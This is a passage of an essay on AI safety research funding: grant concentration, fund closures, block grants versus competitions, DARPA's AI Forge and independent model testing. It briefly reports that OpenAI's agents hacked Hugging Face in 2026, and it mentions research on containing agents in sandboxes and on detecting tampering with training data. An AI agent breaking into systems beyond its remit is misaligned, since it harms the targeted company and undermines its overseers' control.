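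| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, applicants just above the funding cutoff won more than twice as much in major Dutch and European grants as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000 even without counting the first grant. The first grant did not noticeably increase the winners' publications or citations, so a better research record doesn't explain the gap. The award may have impressed later reviewers, or it may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

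Part of the gap arose because people who had narrowly lost stopped applying. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 25% of the near-losers won one, compared with 44% of the near-winners. If the near-losers had applied as often as the near-winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% would have won a grant instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, discouragement accounts for about 30% of the difference, though the share could be higher in other countries.

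The Dutch programme was young scientists' main source of funding, so narrowly missing a grant there probably hurt them more than it would have if there had been many funders of similar size. A single AI safety fund would put applicants in much the same position. As an inexpensive remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came. The Alignment Project gave its unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so those who nearly made the shortlist could not know it.

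Early funding advantages can last for decades. Katz and Matter (2017) found that a small group of researchers and institutes received a growing share of American biomedical funding between 1985 and 2015. Investigators who started among the best funded tended to remain so.

Nobody seems to have measured cumulative advantage in AI safety, but funders there do build on each other's choices. According to Manifund, BlueDot offers to introduce winners of its grants for new projects to larger funders, including Coefficient and Longview. Applicants BlueDot turns down therefore miss out on these introductions as well as the grant.

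### Why more funders may not mean more winners

Many funders in one country can still give most of their money to the same people. *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) found that Danish funding was heavily skewed towards a small elite and a narrow set of topics. Madsen and Aagaard think this probably happened because public and private funders had overlapping priorities, looked for the same signs of excellence and did not coordinate. Research Professional News reported that women made up a larger share of the researchers who received less money.

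Suppose three funders each make ten grants to the same pool of 100 applicants. Together they fund ten people if they all make the same choices, about 27 if each chooses at random, and 30 only if their choices never overlap. A merged fund with the same money could always fund 30 by giving nobody more than one grant.

Merging funds can spread money more widely, but only if the merged fund uses its knowledge of the whole field to avoid paying the same people repeatedly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) main round in 2026 recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations, so almost none received more than one. But a merged fund can also use that knowledge to favour people with the best records, and applicants it rejects have fewer other funders to approach.

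### A few large grants or many small ones

A funder could also reach more people by making smaller grants. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested whether larger grants produce more science per dollar. They studied university researchers in three disciplines who had money from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They counted each researcher's papers, citations, citations to the most cited paper, and highly cited papers over four years.

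Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact by these measures, and each additional dollar generally added less than the one before. Researchers who also received money from Canada's main health research funder were no more productive than those who didn't.

If the benefit of a grant rises with the square root of its size, four grants of $1 million produce twice as much as one of $4 million. But this assumes that a project can start with any amount of money. Suppose instead that a project has a fixed cost m, such as equipment or a minimum team, and a grant of size g produces:

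√(g − m)

Output per dollar is then highest when g = 2m, so the best grant is twice the fixed cost. That is $40,000 for someone who needs $20,000 to get started, and $100 million for a laboratory that needs $50 million of staff and computing power. The square root is only an example, but it shows that diminishing returns are compatible with some very large grants.

Other research suggests that the fixed cost is usually modest. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) cites evidence that research groups need roughly five to eight members to work well, but finds no conclusive evidence that they become more productive per person as they grow beyond that. *Crowdfunding science* cites a study of American medical researchers whose productivity levelled off once they had more than $700,000 a year in direct funding.

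In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed the literature and found many studies in which larger grants brought constant or diminishing returns. They cautioned in Research Professional News that the results were not clear-cut and that many of the studies had weaknesses. Funders have nevertheless moved towards larger grants. The average grant in the largest programme of China's national science foundation rose from 180,000 yuan in 2001 to 720,000 in 2020, according to *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*.

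These findings may not apply to AI safety, because papers and citations are a poor measure of whether research has made AI safer. Redwood Research, a safety research group, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. The investigation could change how companies contain their models even if no academic cites it. But a method that makes models both safer and more capable might attract thousands of citations from people who only want the capability.

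Citations can also reflect money and reputation. Katz and Matter found that a researcher's funding strongly predicts the measures that policymakers use to judge research. If well-funded researchers get extra citations because they are well known, Fortin and Currie's results may overstate the benefit of large grants. But a four-year citation count would miss the benefits of a large team that spends years on a hard problem.

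### How AI safety money is spread

The average size of AI safety grants varies enormously between funders.

| Source | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's grant to Resolution, 2026 | 1 | $160 million | $160 million |
| Coefficient's main AI fund, public list for 2025 | 189 | $324.3 million | $1.7 million |
| SFF main round, 2026 | 115 | $63.1 million | $549,000 |
| Alignment Project | 60 | £27 million | £450,000 |
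| Long-Term Future Fund, since 2017 | Over 820 | Just under $35 million | About $43,000 |
| Manifund, 2026 to 1 November | About 167 | $7.05 million | $42,000 |
| BlueDot, to 1 November 2026 | 1,276 | $9.15 million | $7,200 |

The largest grant in the table is $160 million from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a new nonprofit that does research on AI alignment. That is more than four times the whole budget of the Alignment Project and about 17 times as much as BlueDot had given to everyone it funded. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient is its only funder so far and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The grant came from talks between the two organisations, without pooled funding or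 a competition.

By late November 2026, Rapid Grants, which are worth up to $20,000, made up 92% of the awards listed on BlueDot's grants page but only 36% of the money. Another 45% of the money went to 84 people who were moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time.

The Alignment Project is the best test of how a merged competition spreads its money, though there is no set of separate competitions to compare it with. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, while the 60 funded projects came from only eight countries. At most 60 of the 466 institutions, or 13%, could have led a winning project. Some of this concentration is unavoidable when a competition funds so few applicants.

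Luck is unlikely to explain why 34 countries won nothing. Even if each had sent only one application, a lottery with the project's 7.5% success rate would have shut out all 34 only about 7% of the time, and with three applications each, almost never. The strongest proposals may have come from a few countries, or the reviewers may have favoured familiar places and styles of writing. The totals don't show which, and a different panel might have made the same choices.

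Public grant records don't reliably show what share of AI safety money the largest recipients get, and a ranking based on them would be badly wrong, because large parts of the money are missing or appear only as lump sums. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources, estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million, but it lists individual grants for only 9% of that. Coefficient's public list leaves out its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood.

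Grant announcements give a rough minimum for the share of funding that goes to the field's top three recipients. Coefficient has committed $160 million to Resolution, over $70 million to Redwood and $68 million to Epoch AI, a total of about $298 million. If these commitments count in full this year, the top three receive at least about 16% of the $1,852 million that Manifund's funders expected to give in 2026. Excluding Resolution's conditional $52 million lowers the minimum to 13%, and spreading the grants over the years they cover would lower it further.

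Coefficient's money has also become more concentrated. The average grant on its main AI fund's public list rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the first ten months of 2026. The list omits the Resolution and Redwood grants and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. Including them raises the 2026 average to about $6.2 million. Coefficient reports that most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from this year.

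Organisations that receive large grants sometimes pass money on to others. Resolution has a small budget for regranting, and Coefficient's $25.6 million in core support for BlueDot is about 36% of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised. Many of the people in the bottom row of the table may therefore have received Coefficient's money, even though BlueDot chose them.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

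For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the usual place to ask for a small AI safety grant. It was part of EA Funds, a group of funds run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and also supported some projects outside AI. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database shows only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026.

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained the decision to close it in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that there were few other AI safety funders when the fund started in 2017, but several now make large numbers of grants. He and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable. He thought full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research to understand it deeply.

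Parikh also described a problem with having the Centre for Effective Altruism as the fund's legal home. Many of the grants that excited him most went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the Centre to legal and reputational risks, so he found himself considering only what it could comfortably handle. He thought this was a reasonable policy for the Centre, but he didn't want to work under it.

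Several funds that share a legal organisation can save on administration, but each fund's managers then have reason to worry about the other funds' riskiest grants. A $20,000 grant to an unknown researcher may need nearly as much legal work as a $2 million grant. A host organisation with many other programmes to protect will tend to prefer the larger, more conventional grant.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects in its field, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees on this money because some of the fund's managers were also involved with Lightcone. A commenter pointed out that fees were a minor conflict of interest in such a small field, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving out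 the money.

The Transformative AI Fund usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000, and applicants don't need an introduction. The fund argued in its launch post that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many larger funders don't make grants that small. The Centre is also trying to make unusual grants easier to handle. Nearly three months after launch, however, the fund had one full-time employee and had not published any grants.

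Small donors also lost some of their usual options. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate effectively, runs a fund for reducing catastrophic risks. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the fund left the choice of grants to the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closing too. Giving What We Can will hold some or all of the money donated from October 2026 until it has assessed possible replacements in early 2027.

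Small grants have become more common overall despite the closure. BlueDot made more of them in 2026 than the Long-Term Future Fund had made since 2017, and they totaled more than the $5 million to $6 million the older fund usually gave each year. But BlueDot's average grant is about a sixth the size of the older fund's, and people who want a small grant now depend heavily on BlueDot.

### What changed when BlueDot took over Coefficient's programme

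In September 2026, Coefficient also handed BlueDot its programme for people who wanted to start or change careers, along with a grant to support it. The two organisations had begun reviewing applications together in May. BlueDot had a similar programme, so applicants now have one programme to apply to instead of two.

The terms are different as well, as a comparison of Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* with BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* shows.

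| | Coefficient's programme | BlueDot's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degrees and PhDs | Eligible | Generally not funded |
| Part-time study | Funded in some cases | Full-time commitment required |
| Size | No range given | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Countries | Any | Not 23 countries and territories, including China and India |
| Decision | Usually within six weeks | About two weeks |
| Progress reports | Changes in income or enrolment | Weekly updates and regular meetings |

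BlueDot is faster and offers advice as well as money. Its Rapid Grants can also cover some of the shorter or part-time work that the new programme excludes. But at least two of the four people profiled on Coefficient's page would probably have struggled to get the same support from BlueDot.

One of them, Alexandra Souly, left a job as a software engineer at Microsoft to take a master's degree in machine learning. She later helped write StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well AI models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and joined the UK AI Security Institute. Another, Cecil Abungu, used a grant for a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge while working for a programme that trains African researchers in AI governance. Coefficient presumably picked its best examples. BlueDot thinks a degree isn't the most direct route into useful work for most people, though it allows exceptions, and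 this view may well be right if powerful AI arrives within a few years.

The Future of Life Institute also paused its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reviewed the programme. Each decision may make sense on its own, but together they leave aspiring researchers with fewer ways to fund a degree, and no single organisation had to consider the combined effect.

The list of excluded countries could matter even more, since over a third of the world's people live in China and India. Lightcone Commons will probably be unable to pay people in India either. Legal restrictions on payments may leave the funders little choice, but a programme that moves to a new organisation becomes subject to that organisation's restrictions. Astralis, which runs a pooled fund for AI safety work in Europe and Asia, including China, could fill part of this gap, but it doesn't accept unsolicited requests.

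### The case for large teams

Some AI safety research costs far more than a small grant can cover. Resolution wants to use AI systems to do much of the theoretical work in alignment and then test ideas in experiments. It needs to pay for those systems and for the specialised chips that run its experiments, although it does not plan any large training runs. It also wants researchers from different areas to be in constant contact, which is hard to arrange when each has a separate one-year grant.

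Salaries are another reason for large grants. Resolution pays much more than most nonprofits and universities because AI companies compete for the same people. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets for salaries and computing power, and argues that organisations need time to grow before more money arrives.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) sets out similar arguments from other sciences. Some researchers are far more productive than others, and past work helps predict which ones. Large centres can also share facilities, such as telescopes and supercomputers, that small teams could not buy.

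Computing power is the most convincing of these reasons, because half the chips a project needs may be of little use. The benefit of higher salaries depends on where the new hires come from. If Resolution hires someone from an AI company who would otherwise have made models more capable, the field gains a safety researcher. But according to Resolution's launch post, its founding team included people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a small research group. They may get more done together than before, but the field has gained fewer new researchers than Resolution has hired. Smaller groups may also have to raise salaries to keep their staff.

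### The case for spreading the money

Small grants let funders try out people who don't yet have a track record. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its projects to achieve little and a few to do extremely well. If nobody can tell in advance which will succeed, it makes sense to give many people small grants and then give larger ones to those who do well. The Dutch study is a reason for caution, because the people who seem to do well at first may just be the ones who were lucky enough to get a grant.

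Open applications can also turn up ideas that funders would never have looked for. A funder that starts with a list of organisations it wants to create will mostly find people who fit the list. Coefficient increasingly starts with such a list, so a small fund that considers all kinds of proposals may contribute more than its share of total funding suggests.

Rival approaches are valuable when researchers in the same organisation share assumptions. Resolution plans to pursue several ideas at once, any of which could be enough to give people more confidence in an AI system. Suppose an organisation works on ten ideas that all depend on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each idea has a 20% chance of working. The overall chance that at least one idea works is about 45%. If two organisations with unrelated assumptions work on five ideas each, the chance rises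 to 56%. The advantage disappears if the smaller organisations lack the staff or computing power to give their ideas the same chance of working.

Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, gave a similar reason for supporting the Alignment Project. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, she said the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. OpenAI also does its own alignment research, so the outside researchers it funds can find mistakes that its staff share.

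Some funders treat spreading resources widely as a goal in itself. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, argues that AI is concentrating computing power, talent and decisions in too few hands. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invited proposals for grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, and offered computing power and office space. But the institute strongly preferred people who would spend time at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, so researchers who couldn't travel to either city had little chance of a grant.

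## Block grants and merged government programmes

Most funders choose the people or projects they pay for, even when they spread their money widely. With a block grant, the university, laboratory or regional government that receives the lump sum makes that choice. If five ministries combine their AI safety budgets into one competitive call, decisions become more centralised because a single panel ranks all the proposals. If they instead divide the combined budget into block grants for ten universities, decisions become less centralised because each university chooses which of its own researchers to fund.

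Many countries use both block grants and project grants. British universities receive a lump sum based largely on the quality of their past research, and their staff also compete for project grants from the research councils.

### When recipients choose better than a panel

Suppose many laboratories each have ten ideas, the government can pay for one idea in ten, and the value of the ideas follows a bell curve. If a central panel could see every idea's true value and funded the best tenth, the average funded idea would be 1.75 standard deviations better than the average idea. If each laboratory instead used a block grant to fund its own best idea, the difference would be 1.54 standard deviations. Block grants do a little worse because money can't move from a laboratory with no good ideas this year to one with three.

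In reality, both the panel and the laboratories make mistakes. The benefit of choosing is proportional to the chooser's accuracy, measured as the correlation between their scores and the true values. The table shows how much more accurate the laboratories must be to do as well as the panel. The required difference depends on how much of the variation in value comes from some laboratories being consistently better than others.

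| Share of variation that lies between laboratories | Extra accuracy the laboratories need |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| A quarter | 32% |
| Half | 61% |

A laboratory's leaders know their colleagues and have seen the early results, so they could plausibly be 14% more accurate than outsiders who have read only a short proposal, but a 61% advantage is harder to believe. Block grants therefore suit a field where the institutions are of similar quality, or where the government can tell which are better and give them larger sums.

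The calculation assumes that laboratories want what the government wants. A university might instead favour a powerful department, or spend money meant for AI safety on making AI systems more capable. The American government's block grants show what can happen when the recipient's priorities differ from the funder's.

### The American merger of 1981

The US federal government pays for much of what the states do in health, education and welfare, mostly through "categorical" programmes, each with a narrow purpose and its own rules. In 1981 Congress merged dozens of these programmes into nine block grants, in the same law that made President Reagan's first large spending cuts. *Block Grants* (1995), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, counts about 50 merged programmes out of the 534 then running. *Block Grants: Historical Overview and Lessons Learned*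 (Finegold, Wherry and Schardin, 2004) counts 77.

The table compares what Congress gave the old programmes in 1981 with what it gave the block grants a year later, in millions of dollars.

| Block grant | Old programmes, 1981 | Block grant, 1982 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community services | 525 | 366 | −30% |
| Alcohol, drug abuse and mental health | 585 | 432 | −26% |
| Primary care | 327 | 247 | −25% |
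| Social services | 2,991 | 2,400 | −20% |
| Maternal and child health | 455 | 374 | −18% |
| Preventive health | 93 | 82 | −12% |
| Education | 536 | 470 | −12% |
| Home energy assistance | 1,850 | 1,875 | +1% |
| Community development in small cities | 926 | 1,020 | +10% |
| Total | 8,288 | 7,266 | −12% |

Congress cut total funding for the nine grants by 12%, or about 17% after inflation. Neither of the two grants that gained money was a merger of several narrow programmes. Energy assistance replaced a single programme, and community development had been a block grant since 1974. The other seven grants together lost 21%. But primary care lost a quarter of its money even though it also replaced a single programme, so merging doesn't fully explain which grants lost money. And because Congress merged the programmes and cut their funding in the same law, nobody can tell how deeply it would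 have cut them if it had left them separate.

State officials found the new system easier to run. Texas had previously needed to send Washington 90 copies of five grant applications for preventive health alone. Florida replaced several education bureaus with one. But the states also took over management work from federal agencies. GAO could not calculate the net saving because states defined administrative costs differently and had kept poor records of them before the merger. Savings on paperwork could have made up for the whole cut only if the merger had removed paperwork that took up at least 12% of the old programmes' spending.

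GAO's *Block Grants* (1985) found that the first two years went fairly smoothly in the 13 states it examined, which received about 46% of the money. The states softened the cuts with leftover funds from the old programmes and some of their own revenue. The change was harder in energy assistance and community services, where the states had less experience because the federal government had paid for nearly everything or dealt directly with local organisations. Block grants seem to work best when the recipient already knows how to do the work.

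The states also used their freedom to change Congress's priorities. In 1982 and 1983 the 13 states moved about $125 million between block grants, 90% of it from energy assistance, which Congress had protected, to social services, which Congress had cut by a fifth. This may have been a sensible response to local needs, but it would have disappointed a funder that cared specifically about energy bills. Similarly, an AI safety funder that gives a university money for "responsible AI" risks the university spending it on work other than safety.

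In 1982, states received most of the block grant money in proportion to what they had received from the old programmes. This eased the transition, but states with more poor people or higher costs did not necessarily get more. Three of the block grants were still largely tied to the 1981 shares in 1995. Merging programmes into block grants can therefore preserve an old distribution for years, whereas a competition at least gives newcomers a chance to win funding.

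Congress gradually took back some of the freedom it had given states. Between 1983 and 1991 it added or changed spending minimums and ceilings 58 times in nine block grants. It worried that states were neglecting national needs, but it knew too little about their spending to be sure. The 1981 law had let states decide what to report and how, so their figures were hard to compare. GAO thinks this lack of information may have encouraged Congress to add restrictions. After enough of these changes, a block grant resembles a set of narrow programmes again. This may be one reason experts disagree about which grants count as block grants, a disagreement that the Congressional Research Service's *Block Grants* notes.

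### Why a broad budget is easier to cut

Some of the 1981 block grants shrank further. Finegold and colleagues concluded that the real value of block grants tends to fall over time, even when they start with more money than the programmes they replaced. *Block-Granting Low-Income Programs Leads to Large Funding Declines Over Time* (Reich, Shapiro and colleagues, 2017) found that combined funding for 13 large housing, health and social services block grants fell by about 27% between 2000 and 2017, after adjusting for inflation. The largest of these is the cash assistance grant for poor families, which Congress fixed at about $16.5 billion a year in 1996 and has not raised since, so inflation has roughly halved its value.

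Suppose a government spends $200 million on AI safety through ten programmes of $20 million each, and wants to save $20 million. If it closes one programme, the researchers who depend on it lose the full $20 million and will fight hard to keep it. If it has already merged the ten, it can cut the single budget by 10%. Each group then expects to lose about $2 million, and some hope to lose nothing. A campaign to save the budget would help all ten groups, so each has a reason to leave the campaigning to the others. Donors who share a project face the same free-riding problem, except that here the groups share the cost of lobbying.

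A block grant also leaves the recipient to decide which work to stop. A minister can announce a 10% "efficiency saving", but a university then has to tell a research group that its money has run out, and the group may blame the university.

This is a plausible explanation for the American figures, but the evidence for it is weak. Reich and colleagues work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes cuts to programmes for poor people, and they had no comparison group of similar programmes that Congress had left separate. Politicians may also choose block grants because they already want to spend less. Brookings' *Block grant mania* cites Urban Institute scholars who wrote in 1995 that some conservatives saw block grants as a way to cut spending. If so, the cuts that follow a merger are partly due to that earlier wish to spend less, and only partly to the merger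 itself.

Narrow budgets can also be easy to cut. A government can drop a $5 million programme with few supporters without anyone outside the field noticing, but a $200 million cut might make the news. If every programme has defenders, though, a government will struggle to close the ones that are no longer useful. This is a problem in AI safety, where a line of research can become outdated within two or three years.

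A government can also offer much of the flexibility of a block grant without giving up all control. Brookings argues that it can combine budgets and give local officials more authority while still monitoring the results. For AI safety, a ministry could give a university five years of money for work on AI control, let it choose the projects, and require it to publish how it spent the money. The university could change its plans, and others in the field could see what work a funding cut would put at risk.

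### Block and competitive funding in science

Research on universities gives little support to the idea that more competition always produces better science. *University research funding and publication performance* (Auranen and Nieminen, 2010) compared university systems in eight countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, on how much they relied on competition and rewards for output, and on how many publications they produced for their money. The systems differed greatly in how competitive they were, but the more competitive ones were not consistently more efficient.

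Eight countries are too few to separate the effect of competition from other differences between them, such as salary costs and how each country counts research spending. Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*, reduced the accounting problem by looking at changes instead of levels. They divided the percentage growth in a country's highly cited papers by the percentage growth in its funding, so a country whose funding rises by 10% and highly cited papers by 12% scores 1.2. A country that counts its spending in an odd way can still get a fair score if it counts the same way every year.

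They found that the more efficient systems tended to give institutions a large share of their money directly and evaluate the results carefully afterwards. Less efficient systems tended to exercise strong control in advance, through competition for project grants or through powerful university managers. The finding about managers matters for block grants, because a lump sum may bring little benefit if a university's management then runs its own version of a central panel. However, the study rests on comparisons between countries, and they called for more and better data.

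How competitive funding compares with block funding may depend on the researcher. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) used a survey of scientists in Japan, where the government had been moving money from block grants to competitive projects. They compared papers by funding type and measured each paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of references was. Papers with competitive funding were more novel on average than those with block funding, but this held only for high-status researchers, such as senior and male scientists. Among junior and female scientists, competitive funding was associated with less novel work.

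One explanation is that panels accept unusual ideas from famous researchers and want safer ones from everyone else. Junior researchers who know this will propose safer projects. But the study could not assign funding at random, so its result may partly reflect which researchers applied for which type of funding. Unusual references are also only a rough sign of an original idea.

If the result carries over to AI safety, it is a reason not to rely on competitions alone, because many people in the field are early in their careers. But block grants would help only people employed by an institution that receives one. An independent researcher with an unusual idea gets no share of a university's lump sum and may have to apply to an open call or a regrantor.

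### Funding people instead of projects

A funder can select researchers through a central competition and then let them choose their own projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, does this in biomedicine. It appoints scientists for renewable seven-year terms, lets them change direction, and is fairly tolerant of early failure. A typical NIH project grant is shorter and pays for work the applicant has described in advance.

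Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators, whose terms then lasted five years, with scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but mostly relied on NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its record before the HHMI appointments resembled the investigators'. By their preferred estimate, HHMI raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work. One would expect increases in both kinds of paper if freedom encourages scientists to take risks.

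The study has two limits. HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptionally well, and may notice promise that their publication records don't yet show. HHMI also gives them generous funding and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from freedom. A funder that simply removed the project plan from an ordinary grant might see a much smaller effect.

The approach would be hard to apply to newcomers to AI safety, because HHMI relies on long records of past work. It better suits the few researchers whom most funders already trust. Five years of flexible funding would spare them repeated applications and give reviewers more time to assess people they know less well. However, a mistaken award would also last five years, and AI could change drastically in that time.

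### The UK AI Security Institute's own budget

The British government puts most of its AI safety money into its own institution, the UK AI Security Institute. In 2025 the Institute gave its budget as about £66 million a year, or around $88 million at the exchange rate used earlier for the Alignment Project. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give in 2026. The Institute spends the money mainly on its own staff, who test AI models and do research. This funding is closer to core support than to a block grant, because the Institute is part of a government department and ministers can redirect it. But within its remit, the Institute decides how to divide its effort between topics such as cyberattacks and alignment.

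The AI Security Institute's grant programmes are much smaller than its core budget. Even if it paid out the Alignment Project's whole £27 million in one year, that would equal about 40% of the core budget. The Challenge Fund started with £5 million. The Institute's first grants, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt services such as banking, healthcare and energy.

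In-house funding has a clear advantage when speed matters. The Challenge Fund promised a decision roughly 8 to 10 weeks after an application if everyone kept to the timetable, and a first meeting within two weeks of signing the grant agreement. If an AI company released a worrying model in the meantime, the Institute's own researchers could start studying it the same day. They may also have access to models and confidential information that a university team could not get.

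Outside grants bring in people who won't join the civil service or who work in other countries. They also support ideas that the Institute's staff have not thought of, although the Challenge Fund limited this by asking for work within the Institute's remit. The Institute's researchers help choose the grants, which gives them considerable influence over the outside work.

The grant budget is also easier to cut than the budget for in-house research. If the Institute has to save money, it can skip a grant round without dismissing anyone, and the researchers who would have won grants won't know they missed out. There is no public evidence that this is why it is unlikely to repeat the Alignment Project this year. But a government that wants outside research to continue would do well to give it a separate budget line and publish the amount for each year.

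### AI Forge

AI Forge takes the opposite approach to a block grant. DARPA leads it, with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science outside medicine, as co-leader. They work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), companies neglect many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because solving them brings no immediate profit.

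Thirteen government bodies sponsor the programme, from the Navy to the intelligence community, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Universities apply to Riverside Research, which administers the programme, but the programme's Governing Council selects the teams. The Council first chooses which short proposals advance to a "Pitch Day", where teams present their plans, and then picks the winners. A diagram in *Frontier AI for National Security* by Marge (2026), the programme's manager, shows DARPA and NSF on the Council.

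The centre also decides the research topics. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, 15 chief AI officers from defence and intelligence agencies, and the two civilian science agencies. The workshop led to a list of 15 challenges for the first cycle, five each on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The challenges include developing secure "sandboxes" that can contain AI agents and finding ways to detect tampering with training data. Each university may submit one proposal, which must address one of the challenges, so researchers with other ideas have to wait for another cycle or seek funding elsewhere.

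This gives the government work it already wants, and several of the challenges would matter to anyone worried about losing control of AI. The forum post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* argues that bringing government, academia and industry together is a crucial step towards using alignment research in government and the military. But companies and defence officials have good reasons to prefer problems they already face. Research that casts doubt on whether the military should use advanced AI at all would fit poorly with those priorities.

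AI Forge considers only the first valid proposal from each university. Researchers can submit directly with a signed letter from their administration, so a university with several interested teams must either hold its own contest or accept whichever team submits first. Its researchers can still join any number of teams led by other universities, and losing teams can submit a revised idea in later cycles, held roughly every six months.

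The lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign participants need approval. These rules are understandable for a security programme, but they exclude many AI safety researchers from leading a project.

In October 2026 the Pentagon named AI Forge in a new agreement with NSF and put it at $40 million, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*. If all of this went to projects at the first cycle's limit of $1.5 million each, it would fund 26 projects. Spread over four cycles, that would be six or seven winners per cycle for 15 challenges. The real number depends on administrative costs and on who pays for computing, which applicants budget for separately. In late August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so it is too early to judge the research.

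Dividing the $40 million equally among those 129 institutions would give each about $310,000, enough to employ roughly two researchers for a year at the cost assumed earlier. Few could build a serious research group with that. A better block-grant scheme would give four universities $2 million a year for five years and let each choose its own problems. It would support steadier teams and probably more unusual ideas, but the government could no longer direct them towards its 15 challenges, and most universities would get nothing. Since nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, there is a case for funding some research through block grants and some through directed programmes.

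AI Forge does not appear to have replaced the separate programmes of its thirteen sponsors, so for now it adds a route to funding instead of removing several. Its broad sponsorship may protect it, since twelve sponsors would remain if the Navy lost interest. But the programme is a tiny part of each sponsor's budget, and each may expect the others to defend it.

In September, Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced a larger change elsewhere at NSF, which is consolidating and simplifying its funding calls. The agency will let some exceptional researchers request five or more years of support, similar to HHMI's approach, and will offer faster grants for exploratory work, with applications of only a few pages. It also plans to try golden tickets. These changes respond to several of the problems with competitive calls described earlier. They come as overall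 federal science funding is set to decline in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

The 1981 merger also simplified programmes while cutting their funding. The states' experience is only a partial guide, because NSF will still judge applications to the merged calls itself. For AI safety, the main risk is that the field becomes harder to see in the budget. In 2023 NSF ran a call on the safety of machine learning systems, with money from Open Philanthropy. A philanthropist can add money to a call like that and check what it paid for. If safety researchers instead apply to a general computer science programme, their share of the funding could fall by half without anyone deciding to cut it.

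## Paying for independent tests of AI systems

A company that builds an AI system gains from a reassuring test result, because a worrying one can delay a launch, alarm customers or attract regulators. The same company usually decides who may study the system before its release, and sometimes it also pays the tester. By contrast, when a government or foundation funds ordinary safety research, nobody involved has much reason to want a particular answer.

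Outsiders can rarely check a test of an unreleased model afterwards. If a university makes a mistake in a study of a public model, another group can repeat the experiment. But a team that spends three weeks with an unreleased model may be the only outside group ever to see it in that form. Having a second team run the same test may therefore be the only way to find out that the first team was wrong, even though this duplication would look wasteful in most fields.

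### What happened when polluters paid their auditors

The best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed these arrangements for 233 of 473 plants.

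The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so at least 52 of every 59 offenders had a clean report. Auditors tended to put their false readings just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the old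 system made auditors less truthful and didn't just attract dishonest ones.

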